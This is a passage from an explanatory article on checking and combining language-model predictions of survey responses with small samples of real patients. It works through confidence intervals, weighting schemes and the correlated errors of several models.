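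Checking the group itself requires real answers from it, which the evaluator lacks. Researchers have the same problem. Rennard and Xypolopoulos could score only combinations with at least 20 real respondents. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of simulated respondents in two US surveys, left out many small groups and combinations because the surveys could not support the comparisons. It notes that the flattening it found may understate what those groups would face. Published accuracy figures therefore come mostly from groups that researchers can reach.

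Asking a second model is a poor substitute for human judgment, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. All 16 models combined were worth about 25 respondents, only slightly more than the best model alone, which was worth 23. When several models agree about a rare-disease group, they may all be making the same error.

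### What a few real answers can do

Even a small human check can expose a large error. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of second-language patients would accept blunt advice about weight. The clinic asks 20 randomly chosen patients from this group, and eight say yes. The Wilson interval runs from 22% to 61%, so the prediction is probably wrong. If 12 say yes instead, the interval runs from 39% to 78%, which is consistent with the prediction but also with a true figure of 45%.

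If four of six patients say yes, the interval for the share of patients who would say yes is about 30% to 90%, so the check can catch only extreme errors in the model's prediction. It also covers only the questions the clinic asked. A model that predicts patients' views on blunt advice correctly may still be wrong about their views on privacy.

The clinic can also combine the two sources by treating the prediction as a number of extra respondents:

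estimate = (n × real average + w × prediction) / (n + w)

Here n is the number of real respondents and w is the weight given to the model. If w equals the model's true worth, the result is as precise as one from n + w real respondents. Bang and colleagues estimated each model's worth from other surveys, and the method beat using the real respondents alone in all 128 combinations of model and dataset they tried.

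Those datasets described large populations, and the method can make estimates worse if the model is much less accurate for a small group. Suppose the clinic asks 20 patients and gives the model a weight of 20, but the model is worth only two respondents for this group. The average squared error is then 2.75 times the error from using the 20 patients' answers alone. Without earlier answers from the group, the clinic has no good way to choose w. It would be safer to report the patients' answers alone, or to correct the model's individual predictions with a random human sample, as with machine judges.

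Real answers help more when the model receives them before it predicts. In Bang and colleagues' tests on 20 groups from a national US poll, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were worth as much as answers from 27 members of a group when it had only the question, and 163 when it also had the real result for the whole population. Most of the gain comes from simple arithmetic. For example, a model might predict that 70% of all patients and 50% of older patients would accept the advice, while a survey finds that 60% of all patients would. Adding the predicted gap of −20 points to the real 60% gives 40% for older patients. This removes the 10-point error that the two predictions probably share.

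This suits the clinic's budget, because the clinic can survey a random sample of all its patients and use the model only to estimate differences between groups. But the model must predict those differences well. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's results suggest that it may not do so for people who belong to two groups at once, since the predicted difference may reflect only one of the groups.

The clinic should also ask real people every question, even if it can ask only a few people. With money for an average of 50 interviews per question, Bang and colleagues found that asking 50 people every question and adding the model's predictions was equivalent to surveying 81 people. Asking 100 people half the questions and having the model predict the rest was equivalent to surveying 72.

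When only a few people in a group are willing to take part, interviewing them is a better use of their time than asking yes-or-no questions, because they may describe a problem that the clinic didn't think to include in a survey or a prompt.
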